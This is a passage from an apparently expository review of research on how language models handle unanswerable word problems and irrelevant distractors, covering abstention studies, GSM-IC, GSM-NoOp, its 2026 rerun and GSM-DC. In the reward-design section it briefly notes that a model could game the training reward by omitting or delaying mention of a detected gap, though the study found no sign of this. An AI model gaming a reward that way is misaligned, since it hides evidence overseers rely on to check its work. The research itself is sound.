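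Later studies with stricter criteria found lower rates. Gu and colleagues used a judge to determine whether the model had detected the missing conditions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected them in 52.9% of responses and abstained in 21.1%. For a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, the figures were 45.3% and 18.6%. The judge was told that necessary information was missing, and they did not run it on clean questions either.

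*AbstentionOPSD* has the most careful count. Its judge read the question and the trace but not the final answer, and did not count hesitation alone as identifying a problem. Qwen3-4B identified a missing premise, ambiguity or inconsistency in 316 of 404 traces on unanswerable questions, but still answered in 135 of those 316 (42.7%). It failed to abstain on about 214 questions in total, so roughly three in five of its failures came after it had identified the problem. It apparently missed the problem in the other two in five, so abstaining whenever it identified a problem would not have prevented those failures.

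### Training on fifty long responses

To test whether this behavior spreads from one model to another, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no reasoning training, on R1's 50 responses to the formula questions. On GSM8K, its responses became longer for both clean and missing-premise questions, and a gap in length appeared between the two. It also abstained less often.

The change is striking for so few examples, but nearly all of them showed a long attempt at an unsolvable question that ended without abstention, since R1 had abstained on only 6% of the formulas. The result shows that a model can learn the whole pattern by imitation, but not which part of the examples taught it. Training another copy on 50 of R1's responses to solvable questions would show whether long traces alone have the same effect.

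Fan and colleagues suspect that the pattern originates in reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without limiting length, and that other models then copy it. The experiment supports only the claim about copying. It doesn't test whether the pattern first arose in R1's own training, as their explanation requires.

### How people handle the same kinds of question

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared models with people on questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. They recruited 126 people online and analysed 83 after excluding those who failed an attention check. Each participant saw examples of both types of question and then did six trials. In each trial, they chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was missing.

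People identified unanswerable questions well above chance, though less accurately than answerable ones. They took about as long on both. The estimated difference in total time was 3%, with a 95% interval from about −13% to +21%, which is compatible with no difference or with one of up to a fifth. On the mathematics questions, people took about 14% longer when an answer existed. When information was missing, the difficulty of a mathematics problem did not clearly affect how long they spent on it, which fits the idea that they stopped looking for an answer once they found the gap.

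The reasoning models wrote traces at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. In the four models that Tsvilodub and colleagues later trained, traces averaged 1,261 tokens for unanswerable questions and 1,055 for answerable ones. This 20% increase is far smaller than those Fan and colleagues found, possibly in part because the models were prompted to stop reasoning immediately if they found that information was missing.

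The models often kept reasoning after noticing that information was missing. A judge checked whether each sentence stated that required information was missing, and by this measure models identified the gap within about the first quarter of the trace. General hedging did not count, so this result is better evidence of early recognition than R1's average of step 2. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sentences that do and do not make such a statement, was 0.87.

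Models often keep reasoning at length after reaching their conclusion on ordinary questions too. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models on five benchmarks and asked for a trial answer at each step. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. So when a condition is missing, some of the later text is probably unrelated to the gap.

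Time and tokens are also only loosely comparable. The human times include reading and typing, and participants, unlike the models, had to declare whether a question was answerable before they could write anything else. When people answered an unanswerable question, they often relied on their own situation, such as by naming the prime minister of the country they live in. Models more often estimated a missing number, such as a typical number of students on a campus.

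### A reward for stopping at the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues used the position of the gap to design a training reward. Let $n$ be the number of sentences in the trace and $k$ the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. The share of the trace after that sentence is

$$e = \frac{n-k}{n},$$

and the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,e.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the response correctly answers an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. If the judge finds no mention of missing information, $e$ is 0.

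Suppose a model identifies the gap in sentence 10 of its reasoning on an unanswerable question. If it stops at sentence 12 and abstains, $e$ is 2/12 and the reward is about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 40, $e$ is 0.75, and the reward is 0.63 if it then abstains or 0.13 if it answers. Any right response earns more than 0.5, which is the most a wrong one can earn, so the model can never gain by answering a question it should decline.

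A model that answers without mentioning the gap receives a reward of 0.5, four times as much as one that mentions it at sentence 10 and answers at sentence 40. Among wrong responses, the reward therefore favors those that never mention the gap. A model could also reduce the penalty by mentioning the gap later. To save computation, the judge read only the first 1,000 tokens during training, so mentioning the gap after that point carried no penalty.

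Tsvilodub and colleagues found no sign that models delayed the first mention of the gap. It stayed at about the same position in the models with around 4 billion parameters and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter model, while the traces became shorter. These averages can't rule out that the mention disappeared from the traces of some wrong answers, which would make those traces less useful to anyone checking the model's work.

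According to the abstract, abstention improved by 14.7% and traces became 44% shorter on average across the four models. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. Of the simpler rewards used for comparison, one counted only whether the response was right, and another added a penalty for every token beyond a minimum length. The two score columns below cover the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises. The lengths cover both benchmarks and all four models.

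| Training reward | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 1,261 |
| Right response only | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1,170 |
| Right response, length penalty | 0.84 | 0.64 | 243 |
| Right response, penalty after the gap | 0.77 | 0.72 | 591 |

The penalty after the gap preserved accuracy best, but both simpler rewards produced more abstention. Rewarding right responses alone raised recall to 0.85 while shortening the traces by only 7%, so models can learn to abstain without learning to stop early. This suggests that the long reasoning after the gap is not what leads them to answer, since the reward worked well while leaving most of that reasoning in place.

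### Why a model answers after expressing doubt

R1's early doubts don't show that it knew the questions were unsolvable and ignored what it knew, because it may express similar doubts about questions it can solve. Fan and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion when they write that reasoning models do not "dare" to abstain, but their figures can't establish it.

*AbstentionOPSD* provides stronger evidence with a two-sentence prompt that permits a model to abstain. With this prompt, Qwen3-4B and the 8B model both abstained much more often on unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-4B wrongly abstained on only 0.6% of answerable ones. If Qwen3-4B's doubts were equally common on both kinds of question and did not indicate which kind it was facing, permission to abstain should have produced many more false abstentions. The model must therefore have had some way to tell the questions apart,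 whether or not the words in its trace express it reliably.

The model's internal activity also differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. *AbstentionOPSD* trained simple classifiers on Qwen3-4B's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Given one question of each kind, the classifiers ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. They worked equally well on pairs that differ only in the missing premise. However, deleting a sentence can leave a visible trace in the wording. The payphone question in the training set begins "After 16 minutes, that price drops" although it has mentioned no price. A classifier could detect this odd opening even if the model had not identified the question as unsolvable.

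Even where a model recognises the gap, the recognition may be weak. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted the traces of five open models on unsolvable mathematics problems and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly abstained at one or more interruptions in over half of the responses that had originally reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion. But they abstained less often and with less confidence when the original response had ended in an invented answer or no conclusion than when it had ended in abstention. This suggests that many failures begin with an uncertain judgement that later reasoning overturns. When asked, the models could often explain why a question was unanswerable, but the request itself told them that it was.

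Training can make a model much more likely to act on its judgement. When Gu and colleagues rewarded abstention, Qwen3-30B went from abstaining on 40.0% of the gaps it detected to abstaining on 91.7%, while its detection rate rose only from 52.9% to 69.4%. After training on the single payphone question, Qwen3-4B identified the problem in 356 traces, up from 316, and answered anyway in 16 of them, down from 135. Both results are consistent with a habit of answering that training can weaken, but neither shows how the habit arose.

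One of Qwen3-4B's traces in *AbstentionOPSD* suggests what this habit looks like. John goes to physical therapy for six weeks at $125 an hour, but the question doesn't give the number or length of his sessions. The model concluded that there was not enough information. It then reasoned that the user wanted an answer and had presented the problem as solvable, so the intended answer might be $750, for six one-hour sessions. This is a reasonable guess about what an examiner wants, because almost every school problem has an answer, but a bad one if John is a real patient trying to work out his bill.

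However, a mistaken belief about the task cannot explain every failure, since the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested often answered despite a warning that information might be missing. When a model expresses a doubt and then answers anyway, some answers also do less harm than others. R1's final response about Kyle's book stated the 25% discount, so a user who knew the real discount could correct the price.

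## Adding one irrelevant sentence to a word problem

Unlike removing a premise, adding an irrelevant sentence leaves a problem solvable, so a model that solves the original should also solve the edited version. Two influential studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that models often failed to do so, and the second took this as evidence that they copy patterns instead of reasoning. That conclusion depends on the added sentences being irrelevant, and a 2026 rerun casts doubt on whether many of them are.

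### Sentences made from templates

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). The researchers took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The extra sentence might be that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

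The templates vary the topic of the sentence, the person it mentions and the size of its number. The topic is either related to the problem or unrelated, such as somebody's shoe size. The person is either a relative or neighbour of a character in the problem, or a stranger. The number is either within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. Combining these options gave 58,052 questions, and the researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers.

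Even a checked sentence can be odd. In another of their examples, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The answer is still 24, but the father must have been 14 when Claire was born, which might make a careful reader wonder if they had misread the problem.

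The results below are for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models, on a sample of 4,000 questions. Each prompt included one worked example.

| Prompting method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a distractor | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step solution | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Splitting the problem into sub-questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18% |
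| Writing a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5% |
| Step-by-step, most common of 20 answers | 96.0% | 88.1% | 30% |

The last column is a very strict measure, so its results are less alarming than they look. The sample contains about 40 versions of each problem, and a model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 step-by-step answers to each question, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the questions. So the model could still solve nearly all of them, and the extra sentence mostly lowered its chance of success on any single attempt.

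Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were related to the problem. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence shared the problem's topic and 80.7% when it didn't. It was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem and 76.6% when it didn't. The size of the number in the added sentence had less effect.

### GSM-NoOp and the claim about pattern copying

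Researchers at Apple then wrote distractors that fit more tightly into the problem. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can change, and generated 50 versions of each. For a second dataset, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement to the templates that seems relevant but has no effect on the answer. (In computing, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.)

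In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

Accuracy fell for every model they tested. The clean scores here are for the template questions without the added statement.

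| Model | Clean | With the added statement | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The paper's headline drop of "up to 65%" is for Phi-3-mini, which scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% with irrelevant sentences added. The drop is in percentage points and amounts to more than three-quarters of the model's GSM8K accuracy.

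Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. They suggest that models subtract the small kiwis because similar phrases in the training data called for subtraction. They also report that models often treat a "discount" as multiplication, whatever the context. More broadly, they hypothesize that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

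The researchers also tried to help the models by including eight solved examples in the prompt. In one experiment, the examples were versions of the same problem without the extra statement, so the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. This made little difference to some models, but others improved a lot. In another experiment, the examples were different GSM-NoOp problems with solutions that ignored the extra statements. Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

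Chance cannot explain falls of this size. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, and its standard error would be only about 5 points even if the 50 versions of each problem added no information beyond the first, leaving 100 independent questions. The paper's separate finding, that accuracy drops when only names and numbers change, is much weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only eight. Larger numbers in the new versions accounted for about half of those eight cases. Długosz et al. did not examine GSM-NoOp.

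### What models write when they use a distractor

The written solutions show how the models use the extra detail in their calculations. OpenAI hides the full reasoning traces of the o1 models, so the evidence for those models is the explanation in the final response.

In the kiwi problem, o1-mini first calculated that 88 kiwis were picked on Sunday, then noted that five were smaller than average and wrote that "we need to subtract them", without giving a reason. This fits a learned habit fairly well, although a model that had assumed the small kiwis didn't count could have written the same thing.

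In a second example, Liam buys stationery at stated prices that total $291. The question asks for his bill at today's prices, but mentions that everything cost 10% less a year ago because of inflation. o1-preview reduced every price by 10%, labelled the results as last year's prices, and then gave their total, $261.90, as the amount Liam should pay. This error is harder to excuse than the first because no sensible interpretation has Liam paying last year's prices now.

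In a third problem, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. The question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. After calculating the two totals, $90 and $30, o1-mini only needed to subtract one from the other. Instead, it removed the donated items to find the cost of what the customer was "actually keeping", and answered $39. Donating items doesn't change what they cost, so $60 is the better answer. But an "if" clause in a question normally affects the answer, and the model's explanation shows that it treated this one as relevant.

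Some errors involve no such interpretation. In a GSM-IC problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year, and her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With the sub-question prompt, code-davinci-002 applied the neighbour's number to Maria, writing that she buys soap every ten months. With the step-by-step prompt, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. That solution repeats the sentence about the neighbour but never uses the ten months in the calculation. A distractor can therefore cause an error even when its number isn't used, and counting only wrong answers that contain that number would miss such cases.

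*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple arithmetic questions with obviously useless additions, such as a 46% probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. It measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. The model gave the useless text much more attention when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, since a model that has already made a mistake may then give the distractor more attention. Still, it suggests that obviously irrelevant details can distract small reasoning models to some extent.

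### Why a reader may assume that a detail matters

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people interpret one another by assuming that speakers cooperate. Cooperative speakers follow certain maxims, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) sets out in an appendix. The two that matter here are to give neither too little nor too much information and to be relevant.

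Someone who asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and adds that five were small, seems to break both maxims. A listener who assumes the speaker is being cooperative will look for an interpretation that makes the remark useful, perhaps that Oliver is filling an order and the small ones don't qualify. On this account, the answer 185 comes from a reasonable guess about the speaker followed by correct arithmetic.

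Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) defend this way of reading mathematics in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, so even a logically redundant detail can affect how a reader should interpret a problem. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote word problems from equations and then tried to recover the equations from the problems. It produced the original equation 52% of the time and the logically equivalent equation with its sides swapped only 0.2% of the time, so the word problems evidently preserved something about the order. This shows that GPT-4o responds to cues that a purely symbolic solver would ignore, but the experiment contained no distractors.

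The earlier studies provide a check on whether Grice's account explains the errors. If models fail only because they expect details to matter, a sentence with no conceivable bearing on the problem should do little harm. Yet code-davinci-002's score fell from 95.0% to 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic, such as one giving a shoe size in a problem about counting fairground tickets.

Telling the model that some details may be irrelevant should also remove the expectation that every detail matters. Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the step-by-step prompt, and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The share was about the same for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The eight GSM-NoOp examples should have had a similar effect on Llama 3 8B and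 Phi-3, but they didn't help either model. So Grice's account cannot fully explain the errors of older and smaller models, which were often just distracted. For stronger models, the best evidence comes from sorting the distractors by how relevant they could seem.

### The 2026 rerun

In March 2026, a rerun tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had released the GSM-Symbolic questions but not GSM-NoOp, so the rerun needed new distractors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for each of 1,000 template questions, following the three examples in the paper, and 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and found only 117, or 12%, truly irrelevant.

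On all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as far as in the original study. On the 117 questions, which had a different set of distractors, it fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of these falls was statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer training cannot explain the difference in GPT-4o's results, because the rerun used a version that was current when the original paper appeared.

In one distractor that passed, a shop gives 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors, but the customer is buying fewer. If the question is the price of 20 anchors at $10 each, the correct answer is $200, and a model that multiplied whenever a discount was mentioned would answer $170. The sentence states when the discount applies, so the reader doesn't have to guess why it was included. This distractor almost directly tests what Mirzadeh and colleagues reported about discounts, and the small falls on the audited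 set suggest that the three models seldom make that mistake.

One added sentence that failed the audit states that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. This changes the problem rather than just making it ambiguous. Suppose the original problem gives him ten three-pointers, for 30 points. After the review he has seven three-pointers and three two-pointers, for 27. The answer key still has 30, because the instructions for writing distractors were based on the assumption that they left the answer unchanged. A model that reasoned correctly would therefore be marked wrong.

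The scoring adds to the difficulty because the rerun graded only the last number in each response. A reply of "190, or 185 without the small ones" to the kiwi question would count as wrong, although it is arguably the most helpful answer.

An earlier result also suggests that GPT-4o responds to the content of an added detail, not just its presence. When Chatziveroglou and colleagues added harmless background, such as a character's interest in fitness, to 56 questions, GPT-4o's score did not change and o1-preview's fell by 3.6%, or two questions. Some edits included helpful advice, so the result is only suggestive.

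### What the audit can and cannot establish

A sample of 117 questions leaves room for a modest effect. If a model's true accuracy is about 95%, the standard error of its score on 117 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{117}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2 points. The 95% margin is about 4 points either way, and slightly more after allowing for error in the clean score. An observed fall of 2 points is then compatible with a true fall of up to about 6, which would more than double the error rate, from 5% to 11%. The margin is wider still if many of the 117 questions come from the same templates. A fall of 32 points is out of the question, and so is one of 15, but "no effect" is a stronger claim than the sample supports.

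How those questions were selected is a bigger concern. The audit is supposed to remove sentences that a reasonable reader might use. But the auditor is a language model, and if it tends to classify irrelevant sentences as relevant, it will remove the distractors that mislead other language models. The remaining questions would then be easy because the audit had filtered out the hard ones.

For example, the audit rejected a sentence giving last month's sale price for an item, on the grounds that both prices might be valid. But it accepted a sentence about unpaid days that someone took off in February, because the question concerned a later month. If the question asks what the item costs now, last month's price is as irrelevant as the days off in February. The rejected sentence also closely resembles the inflation problem that o1-preview got wrong.

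A few such mistakes could change the result a lot. If GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points overall and by 1 point on the 117 accepted questions, it must have fallen by about 36 points on the 828 rejected ones. If a fifth of the rejected distractors were actually irrelevant and caused the same average fall as the rest, including them with the 117 accepted ones would raise the average fall for irrelevant distractors from 1 point to more than 21.

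A second audit, by Claude Opus 4.6, makes this less likely. It accepted 36% of the distractors, about 340, and accuracy on those did not fall detectably either. With that many questions, the margin is less than 3 points. However, Opus 4.6 had written the distractors and was one of the models under test. A model that labels a detail irrelevant will presumably ignore it when solving the problem, so Opus 4.6's good score on those questions is partly circular. GPT-4o's result is more informative because that model comes from a different developer.

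The two auditors' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. Two auditors who accept 12% and 36% of the items could not score above about 0.40, even if the more lenient one accepted everything the stricter one did. If the figure refers to the decision to keep or drop a question, the auditors agreed on about 100 of the 117. They differed mainly in how strict they were, which makes the small audited set more trustworthy than the kappa suggests. Still, two strong models disagreed on about a quarter of all the distractors.

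The rerun therefore severely weakens the argument that GSM-NoOp shows models can't reason. Accuracy can fall sharply on such questions mostly because the added sentences change the problem or could reasonably seem to. The rerun doesn't show how many of Apple's own distractors had this flaw, because nobody outside the company can check them. Of the three printed examples, the donation is debatable and the inflation problem is plainly an error. For the kiwis, 190 is clearly the better answer, though it is easy to see why a reader might answer 185. People who had not seen the answers could settle much of this by labelling all 945 distractors, including the ones that mislead models.

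### How people do on the same kind of question

Neither Apple's study nor the rerun tested people. The closest comparison is *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021), which gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six matched problems with and without one irrelevant number. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race and 248 drop out. The edited version adds that the contestants came from 10 countries.

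With the extra number, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on one-step arithmetic problems and from 35.6% to 32.2% on two-step problems. The effect was not statistically significant, but accuracy was lower for both kinds of problem in all four grades. These eight comparisons are not independent, because they share problems and pupils, but a small real effect seems more likely than none.

*Word problems*, a review of what makes such questions hard, describes a clearer effect, in which irrelevant information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. Hickendorff suggests that Dutch pupils may be less vulnerable because their lessons use a wide variety of realistic situations. If so, pupils learn to expect that every number matters partly from school, and models trained on similar textbooks could learn it in the same way.

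Pupils lost about 4 points, far less than GPT-4o lost on GSM-NoOp and close to what the models lost on the audited questions. The audited set is the fairer comparison, because a number of countries is obviously irrelevant to a question about the number of cyclists. It is unknown how many adults would subtract the small kiwis in the GSM-NoOp problem.

People who can reason also take shortcuts with word problems. Hickendorff describes earlier research that asked pupils how far apart Brian and Sylvia live if Brian lives 17 kilometres from school and Sylvia lives 8. Many subtracted and answered 9, without considering that the two may live on different sides of the school. The error shows how strongly pupils have learned to expect the usual kind of school problem, but few would conclude from it that they cannot reason.

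### Distractors that are clearly irrelevant and still tempting

A distractor can be difficult without being ambiguous. The sister's 80-metre sprints in the problem about James, and the similar distractors in *DAGGER*, are plainly irrelevant, but a solver who just looks for a number of the right kind could easily pick the wrong one. The GSM-IC results suggest the same, since sentences about a character's relatives or neighbours did more harm than sentences about strangers, though they were no more relevant.

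Another solution is to build problems so that it is already known which details are irrelevant. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) start from a graph of the quantities in a problem and attach distractors at chosen points. A quantity's place in the graph determines whether it matters, so nobody has to judge this from the wording. The method also lets them control how much distraction a question contains.

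## Controlling how much distraction there is and how long the solution is

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context) by fixing each solution before writing the question. They use a graph in which each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps determine the second. The arrows never form a loop, so a solver can always work through the quantities in order. The researchers choose a path with a set number of steps as the solution, then attach a chosen number of other quantities as distractors. Finally, they use templates to turn each quantity into a sentence and place the distractor sentences among the relevant ones.

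A distractor can depend on quantities in the solution, but not the other way around, so deleting a distractor or changing its value can't change the answer. This avoids the ambiguity of GSM-NoOp.

### The supermarket problem

One of their example problems is to find how many Meat Markets there are on the Arts Campus. All the arithmetic is modulo 5 to keep the numbers small. Each number is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 5, so 16 becomes 1.

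| Statement in the problem | Value | On the solution path? |
|---|---|---|
| Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets | 3 | Yes |
| Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets | 4 | No |
| Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes |
| Arts Campus's Seafood Supermarkets equal the sum of Science Park's Zion Markets, Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and its Meat Markets | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which becomes 3 | No |
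| Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets | 4 × 4 = 16, which becomes 1 | Yes |

The answer is 1. The Engineering Campus distractor describes the right kind of shop on the wrong campus. *DAGGER* reports that distractors of this type, which are about a related person or object, led to error rates of 46–94% across the models it tested, higher than with its other types. A solver needs the answer to calculate the seafood distractor, so calculating it wastes effort but doesn't affect the answer.

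### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Since the correct path is known, a program can check the whole written solution. Yang and colleagues report three scores, each of which is all or nothing for a given problem:

- Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- Path accuracy requires the solution to include every needed dependency and no extraneous quantity, but ignores whether the values are right.
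- Answer accuracy requires only the correct final answer.

In one printed example, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4. It passed on path accuracy and failed on the other two measures. That error is unrelated to distraction, and unfamiliar arithmetic probably accounts for some of the failures throughout the benchmark.

The definition of step accuracy doesn't mention extraneous quantities. But Yang and colleagues describe path accuracy as a relaxed version of step accuracy, so a solution that correctly calculates the number of seafood shops and then doesn't use that number should fail both.

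### More distractors, longer solutions

The experiment covered six models, with 1 to 15 distractors and solutions of two to five steps, and used 100 problems for each combination. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none is a reasoning model. Each prompt included five worked examples and a list of how the quantities relate.

Accuracy fell for all six models as the number of distractors rose. On five-step problems, going from 1 distractor to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. These drops are far larger than chance variation would produce with 100 problems.

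Accuracy fell more steeply for longer solutions, partly because errors compound across steps, even if distractors affect each step equally. If Grok-3-Beta had the same chance of success on each of five steps, that chance would be about 84% with 1 distractor and 72% with 15. The same change would lower step accuracy on a two-step problem from 71% to 51%, a loss of about a quarter, compared with more than half on a five-step problem.

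Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict answer format, which the models learned from the worked examples. The scoring probably contributed too. There are only five possible answers, so a model that picks one at random is right 20% of the time. With 15 distractors, GPT-4.1 had a step accuracy of 2%, but lucky guesses could have brought its answer accuracy to about 22%. A solution with one harmless extra calculation is also marked wrong on steps, even if its answer is right. A faulty or cluttered trace can therefore end correctly, but the gap between step and answer accuracy isn't evidence that the model found the answer by some route it didn't write down.

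### The power law

Yang and colleagues summarise the results with a power law,

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta},$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $m$ is the number of distractors and a larger exponent $\delta$ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta they report that $\delta$ rises from about 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step problems.

The larger exponent can't describe step accuracy. Grok-3-Beta's step error rose from 57% to 81%, which implies

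$$\delta = \frac{\ln(81/57)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.13.$$

An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error by $15^{0.49}$, or about 3.8, which would raise an error rate of 57% to more than 200%. A fitted curve doesn't have to pass exactly through the end points, but no reasonable fit to error rates between 57% and 81% has an exponent close to 0.49. That exponent would be possible if the error rate started below about 27%. Answer error is the obvious candidate, since answer accuracy stayed higher, but the paper doesn't specify which rate it fitted and refers readers to a graph of step accuracy.

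Even with the right error rate, the exponent would be a poor measure of how distractible a model is. With the constant chances per step used above, it would be 0.20 for two-step problems and 0.13 for five-step problems, because longer problems have a higher error rate to begin with, which leaves less room for it to rise. It is safer to conclude only that error increased with both the number of distractors and the length of the solution, and not to rely on the size of the exponents.

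### Is it the distractors, or the length and order of the text?

Adding distractors also makes a problem longer and spreads the relevant sentences apart. One printed version of a two-step GSM-DC problem has 16 statements, of which only the second and fifteenth matter.

Sentence order can greatly affect accuracy. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters a target problem and several others to ignore. Shuffling the sentences across problems cut accuracy on the mathematics questions from 89.5% to 55.1%. When the problems stayed intact, moderately increasing their number had little effect on mathematics, though problems on the same topic as the target did more harm than unrelated ones. Some of the decline on GSM-DC may therefore come from having to reassemble a scattered solution.

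In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with logic puzzles and newer models. Each puzzle gives a set of rules and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. To make a distractor, they alter a needed rule or link one of its properties to a new one. If a puzzle needs the rule that every student who passed the exam can graduate, a distractor might state that every student who passed the exam has a scholarship. The rules appear in random order whether or not there are distractors. An automated theorem prover checks that the finished text still has the intended answer.

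| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning set to high) | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning off) | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning off) | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 76.7% | 50.4% |

Turning on reasoning greatly reduced the harm in GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Qwen3-32B still lost 26 points with reasoning on. The best models made so few mistakes that their small drops in accuracy are hard to interpret. GPT-5.4's errors rose from 11 to 21 out of 576 puzzles, and Gemini's rose from 2 to 7.

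Adding 20 distractors made the puzzles about 600 tokens longer. When Zheng and colleagues appended 600 tokens of obviously unimportant filler to the puzzles without distractors, Qwen3-32B scored 75.7%, almost the same as without the filler. So the extra length was not the cause. The control doesn't rule out an effect from scattering the relevant rules, though, because filler at the end leaves them as close together as before.

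Solution length had a separate effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 13 points lower on the puzzles with the longest and most complex chains of rules than on those with the shortest and simplest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with reasoning stayed stable. The puzzles' reasoning chains ran to 20 steps, four times the maximum that Yang and colleagues gave their six models.

### NoisyBench and its 80% fall

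Real prompts often contain much more irrelevant text than a word problem does. *Lost in the Noise* introduces NoisyBench, which adds such text to 11 existing datasets that test reasoning, answering from documents, tool use, and bias and other unwanted behavior. The paper compares four versions of 2,766 questions: one with nothing added, one with a random document, one with an unrelated chat history, and one with a "hard negative", a passage that looks relevant but is meant not to help. Most of the additions are longer than 12,000 tokens.

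The headline fall of up to 80% comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on averaging its scores with the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. With hard negatives, the model scored 0.8 on a retail tool-use test, and its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, while its ordinary mean fell by about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, the harmonic mean fell by 38% and the ordinary mean by about 29%.

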